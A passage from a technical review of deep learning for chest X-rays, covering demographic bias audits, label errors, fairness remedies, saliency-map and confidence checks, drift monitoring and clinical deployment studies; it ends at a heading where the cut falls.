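Test-set resampling makes the groups more alike before researchers compare their error rates. Researchers draw patients at random from each group, and may draw the same patient more than once, until every group has the same mix of ages and the same share of patients with each finding. If the test set has few older Black patients, for example, they draw each one more often. This makes the comparison fairer but less precise, because the repeated patients add no new information.

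Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, used this method to test the proprietary Google model that Ark was later compared with. They took 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 Asian, Black and white patients and used 38,240 of them for testing. Google let outsiders obtain the model's features but not change its weights, so the team trained three small classifiers on the frozen features. They compared these classifiers with a DenseNet-121 trained in full on the same CheXpert images. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%.

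The measure was Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. With the Google features, J for "no finding" was 6.8–7.8% lower for women than the classifier's average across groups, and J for effusion was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients. These are relative differences, so the absolute differences are smaller. For example, if the average sensitivity were 80% at a false positive rate of 20%, J would be 0.60. A J 11% lower would be about 0.53, equivalent to a sensitivity of 73% at the same false positive rate.

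The ordinary DenseNet had smaller gaps than the Google model and was more accurate overall. To find out why, Glocker and colleagues identified the directions along which each model's features varied most. In the three directions most closely related to disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between the sexes or between racial groups showed a significant difference for the Google model, compared with four for the DenseNet. More than 700,000 of the Google model's roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India, which may have contributed, but the team did not have enough information about the training data to tell.

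After resampling, the groups had the same mix of ages and the same rates of disease, so differences in age or disease in the test set cannot explain the gaps. However, resampling does not remove a shift that the network learned during training, and it can only balance recorded variables. The team lists race, age and disease as balanced, but not the X-ray view.

### When the labels are less accurate for one group

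Even a perfectly balanced test can miss a performance gap between two groups if the labels omit more illness in one than in the other. Suppose each group has 100 ill patients, but the labels record 90 in the first and 70 in the second, perhaps because the original radiologists overlooked or left out more in the second. If the network finds 80% of the patients labelled ill and none of the others, its measured detection rate is 80% in both groups, but it finds 72 of the 100 ill patients in the first group and 56 in the second.

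| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled ill | 90 | 70 |
| Found by the network | 72 | 56 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 72% | 56% |

The true gap is 16 percentage points, but the test shows none because it counts the unlabelled patients, 10 in one group and 30 in the other, as healthy.

Label errors can also make a network's performance look unequal when it is not. Suppose each group has 100 patients labelled ill, but 10 of these labels are wrong in the first group and 30 in the second. In both groups, the network finds 80% of the patients who really are ill and correctly calls the mislabelled patients healthy. The measured underdiagnosis rates are then 28% and 44%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

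This matters for the 2021 study because its labels came from software that reads reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked how well such software works for different groups of patients. The later test, in which four labellers all did poorly on reports about patients over 80, suggests that their concern was justified. The true gaps in their networks' performance may be larger or smaller than they measured. To find out, radiologists would have to label enough images from every group.

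### Audits of newer models

The networks in the studies by Seyyed-Kalantari and Glocker predate the current open models. Vision-language models learn by matching images to the text of reports, without labels. That text still comes from the same radiologists, so anything they leave out is missing from this kind of training too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training without labels reduces bias in CheXzero, with a second model, KAD, as a check.

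On 666 CheXpert test images, CheXzero's AUC was 0.938 for effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity, comparable to or better than three radiologists' performance. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs did. A simple classifier trained on CheXzero's frozen features recognised women with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three other radiologists could usually identify sex from the same 480 images but did little better than guessing at race. They had no practice at the task, while the classifier was trained for it.

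The comparison with radiologists is based on very few patients. About 5% of all CheXpert images come from Black patients. If the test set is similar, it includes about 36 such images, and only some of those show any given finding. With 12 cases of a finding, each missed case raises the miss rate by about 8 percentage points. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is implausible for a test set of this size. The team probably treated 1,000 resampled copies of the data as independent samples, which makes the p-value shrink as more copies are drawn, even though the number of patients stays the same.

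The results on MIMIC-CXR cover far more patients. The underdiagnosis rate there was higher for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and it was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. But CheXzero was trained on images from this collection, and the labels came from reports. The age gap would also be expected if the model had learned that young patients are usually healthy.

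Of 48 PadChest findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well, 31 had a gap of over 5 percentage points between the sexes, and 45 had a gap of over 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is based on only 102 images, so chance alone could shift it by more than 10 points either way. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, but these are medical devices rather than a disease.

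CheXzero's gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR were consistently smaller than those of a conventional DenseNet with nearly the same AUC, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. Training on text therefore did not reliably make the model fairer. Adding the patient's sex, age or race to the model's prompt reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

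Rafferty and Rajan tested a conventional network, DenseNet-161, by age and sex on three of their four datasets, excluding MIMIC-CXR. The table gives each group's average AUC over the six labels, with the group's share of the images in brackets.

| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.798 (34%) | 0.901 (45%) | 0.913 (53%) |
| Men | 0.853 (66%) | 0.933 (55%) | 0.958 (47%) |
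| Under 40 | 0.597 (19%) | 0.851 (32%) | 0.682 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.883 (49%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.966 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.746 (32%) | 0.612 (12%) | 0.824 (63%) |

They conclude that performance follows each group's share of the training data, but this fits only some of the results. It fits the poor score for older patients in ChestX-ray14. In PadChest, however, the network did worse on women than on men, although women are the majority. It also did much better on patients aged 40 to 64 than on those 65 and over, who make up almost two-thirds of the dataset. Adding more images of a group may help, but something else must also affect performance, perhaps the mix of illnesses or the quality of the labels.

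The sensitivities are harder to interpret. In CheXpert and PadChest, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower for women than for men. But one of the six labels is "no finding", for which a miss means calling a healthy patient ill. Sensitivity averaged over all six labels therefore mixes missed disease with false alarms, so the higher average for women may not mean that they were underdiagnosed less.

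In ChestX-ray14, the network's specificity was 0.680 for women and 0.776 for men, but the paper's main results give 0.878 for all patients, supposedly at the same thresholds. These figures are inconsistent because the overall specificity should lie between those for women and men. The subgroup analysis may have used different thresholds or images. Some groups were also very small, as a tenth of the PadChest images would include only about 130 from patients under 40. The lower AUC for women in all three datasets deserves a follow-up, but the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable.

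### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example at the start of this section, raising group B's threshold from 0 to 0.5 would cut its underdiagnosis rate from 31% to 16%, the same as group A's, but the share of group B's healthy patients called ill would rise from 7% to 16%.

Setting separate thresholds becomes impractical with many groups. The 2021 study's categories for MIMIC-CXR include two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic groups and three types of insurance, or 180 combinations. A network with 37 findings would need 6,660 thresholds, most of them based on almost no patients. The hospital would also have to know each patient's race, and people do not always describe their race in the same way. If the AUCs differ between groups, separate thresholds may be able to equalise both kinds of error only by making the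 network deliberately worse for one group.

Developers can instead change the training. Reweighting and GroupDRO, also used against hospital shortcuts, work the same way with demographic groups. Another approach is to remove demographic information from the features. One such method, DANN, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the encoder's features and adjusts the encoder until those predictions fail. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that anyone could prevent a network from detecting race, because they found traces of race nearly everywhere in the image. However, their experiments altered the images rather than the information the encoder keeps, which is what DANN changes.

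Preventing a network from telling groups apart has a drawback when the groups differ in health. If groups A and B are equally large, such a network would miss about 22% of the ill patients in each, down from 31% in group B but up from 16% in group A. Its probabilities would also be wrong for both groups. An image given a 62% probability of being healthy would really have a 50% chance in group A and a 73% chance in group B.

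*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects in 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. The networks covered four labels ("no finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four ways of grouping patients (age, sex, race, and sex with race) and six training methods. With ordinary training, the underdiagnosis gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Networks whose features revealed more about the patient's group tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding" and age. This is consistent with networks using demographic information as a shortcut, but doesn't prove that they do.

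The remedies worked on other patients from Boston. The rate at which ordinary networks missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with almost no loss of AUC. But for "no finding", the networks with the smallest gaps in error rates had the largest differences in calibration between groups, as expected from the invented example. They also had lower F1 scores.

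### Whether fairness survives the move to another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on images from five other collections. The networks with the best AUC in Boston generally had the best AUC elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. For eight of the 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston also tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere. The link was weak for three combinations and reversed for the other five, where the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion across age groups, but −0.50 for pneumothorax across groups defined by both sex and race.

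A gap between groups can appear when a network is used at a new hospital. One network trained at Stanford underdiagnosed women and men there at rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that testing only at Stanford would not have revealed.

A developer with data from only one hospital can choose the network whose features reveal least about the patient's group. On average across 42 external comparisons, this led to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN also gave the smallest average gap of the six methods. The p-values are again far too small for 42 comparisons, so it is hard to say how dependable these advantages are. Choosing a network by its features is reasonable, but it cannot replace a test on the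 new hospital's own patients.

X-Raydar needs such a test too. Its main results are averages over all patients, and it is unclear whether anyone has broken them down by sex, age or ethnicity. The 979 exams its developers released would be too few to test most findings. A finding present in 5% of them would give about 49 cases, or roughly 25 women and 25 men. If a network finds 80% of cases in one group and 70% in the other, detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 patients with the finding in each group. A hospital could collect that many for effusion or an enlarged heart, but for rare findings several hospitals would have to pool their cases.

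## Warning signs that a prediction may be wrong

A hospital that uses a network has no labels for its new patients, so it needs warning signs that it can compute from the images and the network's output alone. Some concern a single patient, such as a heat map that highlights the wrong place or a score close to the threshold. Others appear across many patients, such as a sudden change in the share that the network flags.

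### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, builds one from the network's last feature map, which in DenseNet-121 has 10 × 10 positions for a 320 × 320 image.

1. For each feature, the program works out how much the finding's raw score would rise if the feature rose slightly, and averages this over the 100 positions. The result is one weight per feature.
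2. At each position, it multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results.
3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the 10 × 10 grid over the X-ray as a layer of colour.

If the image covers 40 cm of the patient, each position covers about 4 cm, so the map cannot outline a small nodule.

In DenseNet-121, the 100 totals from step 2 add up to the raw score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence for a finding is, but the score already includes all of that evidence.

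### Whether heat maps reveal errors

Developers often display a heat map beside each prediction, hoping that a doctor will distrust a flag for effusion if the map highlights the shoulder. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps reveal errors, using the DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer that they had trained on NIH X-rays and then applied to X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an image with a finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

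The maps often missed the finding. Radiologists outlined 520 findings on Stanford images. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, who marked the most representative point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The DenseNet's hit rate ranged from 96.4% for cardiomegaly at the NIH to 5.3% for pleural thickening in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a hit there is weak evidence that the network judged its size correctly.

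A new hospital has no such outlines, so the team needed a measure that does not depend on them. They used a separate program to mark the chest region (the lungs, the heart and a small margin) and calculated the map's anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the heat map inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest fills 55% of the image and contains 90% of the heat map, *E* is 0.90 / 0.55, or 1.64. A map spread evenly over the image has an *E* of 1. Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses before the analysis:

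1. At a new hospital, maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
2. Maps for false alarms are less concentrated on the chest than maps for correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

The DenseNet's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A change in the maps can therefore show that the images differ in some way, but not whether the predictions have become worse.

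The table shows the results of testing the other two hypotheses on the DenseNet. The AUC here measures how well each signal ranks correct flags above false ones. Confidence is the distance between the score and the threshold. The last column gives the change in AUC from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses confidence.

| Hospital | Share of flags that were false | AUC of enrichment | AUC of confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
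|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was nearly useless at the NIH and Stanford. This makes sense because most false alarms come from something in the chest that resembles the finding. If a network mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule, its map highlights a spot over the lung, as it would for a real nodule. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to a detector fitted at the NIH, for both networks at all three hospitals.

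In Hanoi, enrichment alone gave some indication of whether a prediction was wrong, but adding it to the detector made the detector worse. More concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany false alarms at the NIH, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were less likely to accompany false alarms. LIME and SHAP, two other methods of making heat maps, showed the same reversal for the DenseNet, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

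The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose that maps for cardiomegaly are always concentrated on the chest. If most cardiomegaly flags are right at one hospital and wrong at another, concentrated maps will seem to predict correct flags at the first and errors at the second, even if they cannot distinguish correct cardiomegaly flags from incorrect ones. For the DenseNet, the typical AUC of enrichment within a single finding was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

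Refitting the detector on local labels did not improve its detection of false alarms either. It improved the detection of missed findings by up to 0.052, but a hospital with local labels can make better use of them by resetting its thresholds.

Enrichment (*E*) is a crude measure because it counts the whole chest as the right place. If a network flags an effusion but its map highlights the top of the lung, far from where fluid collects, *E* is still high. A radiologist would notice the mismatch, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the maps. Their results do rule out a simple automatic check, and they are a good reason not to be reassured by a plausible-looking map.

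### The network's confidence

The distance from the threshold was the most reliable signal in the study. For a probability *p* and a threshold *t*, it is

*m* = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log[*t* / (1 − *t*)]

With a threshold of 0.20, a probability of 0.50 gives a distance of 1.39 and a probability of 0.25 gives 0.29, so the first flag has higher confidence. Chapagai and colleagues also measured how much the probability changed when the X-ray was replaced with its mirror image. For the DenseNet at Stanford, this change was about as good as the distance at identifying wrong predictions, but it was worse in the other comparisons.

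A hospital could use confidence to ignore the least certain flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's 1,160 flags were false. Keeping only the half farthest from the threshold lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Confidence is clearly the better guide, but it is still a weak safeguard. More than two in five of the surest half of the flags were wrong. Discarding the other half would also remove about 168 of the 504 correct flags, or a third. The network had already missed 985 of the 1,489 findings in the Hanoi images, so the share it catches would fall from 34% to 23%. It is safer to use confidence to decide which flags a person checks first than to discard the less certain ones.

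Low confidence can also point to missed findings, because many of them score just below the threshold. Among negative predictions, the score's distance from the threshold separated missed findings from correct negatives with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.84. But this works only if the threshold still suits the hospital. Many of the oedema cases that the DenseNet missed at Stanford may have scored so far below the threshold that they looked like clear negatives.

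### Checking the image before the network reads it

Some predictions are unreliable because the network was given the wrong kind of image. X-Raydar is designed for frontal chest X-rays, but a classifier of this kind will still return a probability for every finding when given a lateral view or even a knee X-ray.

The tags hospitals store with each image are meant to prevent this, but they contain many errors. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists check the tags at two hospitals. The radiologists corrected the body part for 3.9% of X-rays at the first hospital and 12.8% at the second. At the first, they also corrected the view for 3.3% of chest X-rays. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* found that the text field describing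 an image named the view only 56.5% of the time. In 2.9% of those cases, relying on the field would have meant treating a lateral view as a frontal one.

Mitsuyama and colleagues trained two free networks to check the image. One identifies the body part and has a separate category for chest X-rays that cut off part of a lung. The other identifies the view and whether the image is upside down or on its side. At hospitals that had supplied no training data, the first network identified the body part correctly 98.5% of the time, and the second was equally accurate for the view.

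The checker is highly accurate, but so are the tags, so a disagreement between them doesn't always mean the tag is wrong. In 1,000 chest X-rays from the first hospital, about 33 have the wrong view tag, and the checker misjudges about 15. If these mistakes are unrelated, the checker will disagree with the tag about 47 times, and the tag will be right in about 14 of them. The checker sometimes mistook PA views for AP views when the heart was large, and AP views for PA views when it was small. It is therefore least reliable when a hospital needs to know whether a heart looks enlarged only because of the projection.

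*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control* presents AutoQC, a set of tools that covers more kinds of fault. AutoQC standardises brightness, erases lettering, crops borders and marks poor images for review. Its developers used five datasets containing 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries, and kept three of the datasets for testing. The table gives AutoQC's main error rates.

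| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Erasing lettering and markers | Complete in 88.5% of images, partial in 2.3%, failed in 0.4%; the rest had none |
| Altering the lungs by mistake | 0.47% of images, because of jewellery or metal on clothing |
| Cropping | 57.2% of images cropped, none wrongly |
| Detecting poor-quality images | Sensitivity 34.0%, specificity 96.7% |

The quality check detected only 34% of the poor images and missed the rest. Most of these had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one dataset. When the team excluded images with those faults, the check detected 100% of the remaining poor images, which had blurring, low contrast, excessive sharpening or wide empty borders. The detection rate in a hospital would therefore depend on which faults its equipment produces.

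The developers built AutoQC to clean datasets before training and have not yet shown that it helps in routine care. It takes about 17 seconds per image on a machine with 100 processors, so a hospital might prefer to run only some of the checks. None of these checks can flag a clear, correctly labelled X-ray of a kind of patient absent from the network's training data.

### Comparing new patients with earlier ones

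Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the patients, the equipment or the way staff take the images. To detect it, a program compares a recent batch of images with an earlier one. It first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, because comparing the images pixel by pixel is not useful. It then tests whether the two sets of lists could have come from the same source.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested data drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group near Toronto took between 2016 and 2020. They fine-tuned a TorchXRayVision network to recognise 14 findings. For each image, they combined the network's 14 outputs with 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. They then compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500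 from a later one.

1. Measure the distance between the two batches. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which transforms the lists of numbers so that differences in spread and shape also show up as differences between averages.
2. Shuffle the 1,000 images into two new batches at random and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times.
3. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one.

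The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave. Over the same period, the network's average AUC hardly changed.

COVID-19 was an unusually large change, because patients with a new pattern of disease arrived while many others stayed away. Detecting smaller changes takes more images. In a second experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the later batch with patients from a single group. With 4,000 images per batch, the test detected the change when they replaced 5% with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With 500 images, it never detected the extra men. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. The cause of the differences between groups is unknown. Because of these differences, a monitor may miss changes that affect only some patients.

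Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent.

### Why accuracy figures can stay the same

The flat AUC in Toronto did not rule out a change in the X-rays. The labels came from the CheXpert labeller, which has no entry for COVID-19, so the AUC could not measure whether the network recognised the disease. An average over 14 findings also hides changes that cancel out. When Kore and colleagues changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the averages moved by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual findings moved more.

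An audit can also go out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital where 90% of patients are men and the network is checked each month on 90 men and 10 women. Suppose that 8% of the alerts for men and 20% of those for women are false. The audit correctly gives an overall rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients then become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the audit still gives 9.2% because its sample has not changed. A drift monitor could show that the sample no longer resembles the hospital's patients, although it would not measure the new error rate.

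### When an alarm does not mean harm

An alarm from a monitor does not always mean that a prediction is wrong. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed a change that a monitor should detect but that cannot affect any prediction. A DenseNet-121 computes its raw scores from a list of 1,024 numbers, *h*, using a final layer *s* = *Wh* + *b*. If *Wδ* = 0, adding *δ* to *h* leaves every score unchanged. The TorchXRayVision networks in the study had 11 working outputs, so *h* could change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting them.

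The team made six such changes. A monitor on *h* raised an alarm for all six, and a monitor on the scores raised none. The team also altered 2,000 NIH images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in contrast. The monitor on *h* raised an alarm in 97% of these tests, and the monitor on the scores in 52%.

Which monitor better predicted harm depended on how harm was measured. A change in the average probability best predicted how much the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and label, would worsen. Its predictions were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the other alterations. But it predicted the loss of AUC worse than the same kind of guess, which is unsurprising because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor on *h* predicted that loss best.

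The alterations were artificial, and the two networks had average AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the NIH images, below the team's preset minimum of 0.75. Two better networks gave the same result for the harmless changes. In an earlier system, *CheXstray* (2022), a label-free drift measure agreed with measured performance on CheXpert and PadChest images. Badea and colleagues' results show that such agreement depends on the kind of change and the kind of performance, so a hospital should treat an alarm as a reason to label some recent cases, not as a measurement of accuracy.

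### Monitoring in hospitals

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated such monitoring at two NHS trusts by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images. For each finding, they kept a running total of the evidence that the tool had started to flag too many patients. They used each patient's age and sex to estimate the probability *p* that the tool would normally flag that patient. A test for whether the odds of a flag have doubled adds log[2 / (1 + *p*)] to the total for each flagged patient and subtracts log(1 + *p*) for each patient not flagged. In the usual version of this test, the total never falls below zero.

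If *p* is 0.10, each flagged patient adds 0.60 to the total and each unflagged patient subtracts 0.10. The total stays near zero while the tool flags 10% of patients. If the odds of a flag double, the tool flags 18% of patients and the total rises by about 0.03 per patient, so it would cross a limit of, for example, 3 after roughly 100 patients. A second total tests whether the odds have halved.

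Both tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings, but the team could report this for only one of the trusts because of a storage limit. They did not measure accuracy, so the stable outputs may still have included many errors. They set each alarm limit to give a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital tracking two totals for each of X-Raydar's 37 findings should expect three or four over the same period.

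Much simpler monitoring also catches real faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 tools it developed, none of them for chest X-rays. Staff found that one tool's weekly count of processed scans had dropped to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the scans no longer reached the tool. The system also sends an alert when images arrive from a new model of scanner, before anyone knows whether the change matters.

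*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a free platform that first runs each network on current patients' images without showing doctors the predictions. The platform records every input and output with the network's version, which gives the hospital a baseline for later comparisons.

If a network reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital loses the routine audits that compare one reader with another. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software calls normal. If 1% of those X-rays contain an important finding, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Measuring the rate precisely, or for each finding separately, would take many more X-rays.

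## What happens when clinicians use these systems

Most of the evidence from patient care concerns proprietary systems. X-Raydar's weights, for example, are available only for non-clinical research. The accuracy of a commercial product is a poor guide to the accuracy of an open network. But much of what happens after either one reads an X-ray depends on how common the finding is, whether doctors notice a wrong answer and how long patients wait for a CT scan, so lessons about these effects from commercial products should also apply to open networks.

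### Four roles and their typical harms

| Role | What the software does | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue | Moves flagged X-rays forward, so that a radiologist reads them sooner | Ill patients it misses wait longer |
| Second reader | Checks an X-ray after a person has read it | False alarms lead to needless scans |
| Aid during reading | Marks findings while a person reads | The reader accepts a wrong answer |
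| Reporting alone | Reports X-rays it considers normal | Nobody sees what it missed |

Moving some X-rays up the queue gives radiologists no extra time, so other patients wait longer. Suppose X-rays wait 48 hours on average, and the software flags 30% of them. If the flagged X-rays now wait only 10 hours on average, the rest wait about 64 hours, including those of any ill patients the software misses.

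When software acts as a second reader, clinicians have to review its extra flags. In the clinical study *Navigating the Spectrum*, the software alone marked 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists did with its help. A false flag that nobody catches can lead to a CT scan for a nodule that does not exist or, at worst, a chest drain for a patient without a pneumothorax. Even useful flags may not reduce the number of CT scans. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) ran an online simulation with emergency physicians and concluded that the software redirected the use of chest CT rather than reducing it.

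Whether the software serves as a second reader or as an aid during reading often depends only on the radiologist's habits. If its marks are already on the screen, the first reading is independent only if the radiologist is disciplined enough to ignore them.

### Two months at a hospital in Vietnam

Two older studies tested software, now several years old, on whatever patients a hospital had. The earlier one, *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), connected a system called VinDr-CXR to the image archive at Phu Tho General Hospital in November and December 2020. The system's training data included the public Vietnamese dataset also called VinDr-CXR, but none of it came from this hospital. The system had no influence on care, so the study tested the software and not the doctors' use of it.

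The main network classified each PA image as normal or abnormal. Its F1 fell from 0.831 on 9,611 images from the developers' own collection to 0.653 on 6,285 examinations at Phu Tho that had a matching radiologist's report. Sensitivity at Phu Tho was 68.6% and specificity was 83.9%.

About half of that fall probably came from the lower share of abnormal images at Phu Tho, not from worse reading by the network. F1 drops when abnormal images become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Radiologists had labelled 48.4% of the training images abnormal, compared with 27.9% at Phu Tho. Had the share at Phu Tho been as high as in the training set, with the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 would have been 0.74.

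The rest of the fall has several possible causes. Many of the missed cases were broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. The radiologists also knew the patients' histories. The reference standard was crude too. A report counted as normal only if it contained an exact stock phrase for each of four regions of the chest, so a normal X-ray whose report was worded differently could be counted as a missed abnormal one.

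Nguyen and colleagues found the result reassuring, partly because radiologists in an earlier study had an F1 of only 0.387 for pneumonia, but the scores are not comparable because pneumonia is a different task and a much rarer label. The share of "normal" results that were wrong is more useful to a hospital. The network called about 4,350 X-rays normal, and radiologists had reported an abnormality in about 550 of them, or 13%. Some of those abnormalities will have been trivial, but a system with this error rate could not report normal X-rays on its own.

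### Four commercial tools in Denmark

In Louis Plesner's 2023 study, radiologists outperformed four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive X-rays that four Danish hospitals took in 2020. The radiologists' readings came from the original reports, which 72 radiologists wrote with the patient's history and earlier images available, while the tools had only the X-ray.

According to RSNA, the tools and the radiologists missed findings at similar rates, but the tools raised more false alarms. The tools' sensitivity was 72–91% for airspace disease (pale areas caused by conditions such as pneumonia or oedema), 63–90% for pneumothorax and 62–95% for effusion. Of the pneumothoraces the tools flagged, 56–86% were real, compared with 96% of those the radiologists reported. For airspace disease, only 40–50% of the tools' positive results were correct.

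For each of the three target findings, specificity was lowest, and false alarms therefore most common, in patients whose X-rays showed four or more other findings. In the published examples, all four tools misread scarring in both lungs as airspace disease and a fold of skin as the edge of a collapsed lung. They also misread an old, rounded corner above the diaphragm as an effusion. These examples suggest two reasons for the false alarms. A chest with many abnormalities has more features that resemble the target, and a network without earlier images cannot determine that a shadow has been there for years.

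Of the 1,647 patients without airspace disease, 875 had at least two other findings. The median age was 72. A tool tested mainly on healthy chests, or on chests with one disease each, will therefore perform better in testing than on a ward. Specificity was also lower on AP views for most tools and findings, and one tool did not assess AP views for effusions.

### A randomised trial of queue sorting

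LungIMPACT, a trial at five NHS trusts, measured what happened to patients, which neither of those studies did. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The software was qXR, from Qure.ai, the company behind the Med-AR encoders. It read every X-ray, and the people writing the reports could always see its marks. The trial randomised only the days on which the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

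| Median time from X-ray to | Sorting on | Sorting off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly. The reports came 13 hours sooner, but 13 hours is about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis. (Even the 13 hours may be too generous. If X-rays from both kinds of day waited in the same queue, flagged ones from sorting days would have pushed back some from ordinary days.)

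Most of the delay came after the X-ray was reported. The median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025, and only 172 patients in the trial had a CT on the day of their X-ray, as the national pathway recommends. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for CT the same day. This required an available scanner but no software, and it cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

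The trial estimated the effect of sorting more precisely for the time to CT than for the time to diagnosis. The confidence interval for the time to CT excludes a reduction of more than 7%. The interval for the time to diagnosis, which is based on 558 cancers, runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so sorting might still shorten it by a week. On sorting days, 3.4% of patients had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on other days, a difference that the medians don't show. With about 43,000 patients in each group, chance alone would rarely produce that gap, but this was not one of the trial's main comparisons, and a simple calculation ignores differences between days. Sorting may have brought a few scans forward, but the trial detected no benefit in the time to diagnosis or the stage of the cancers.

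Woznitza and colleagues advise NHS hospitals not to sort primary care X-rays this way. The advice seems right for services that already report within a day or two. Sorting could save more time where reports take weeks, so a trial there could have a different result. Woznitza and colleagues know of only one other randomised study, which is under way in Glasgow.

### Looking for cancers nobody suspected

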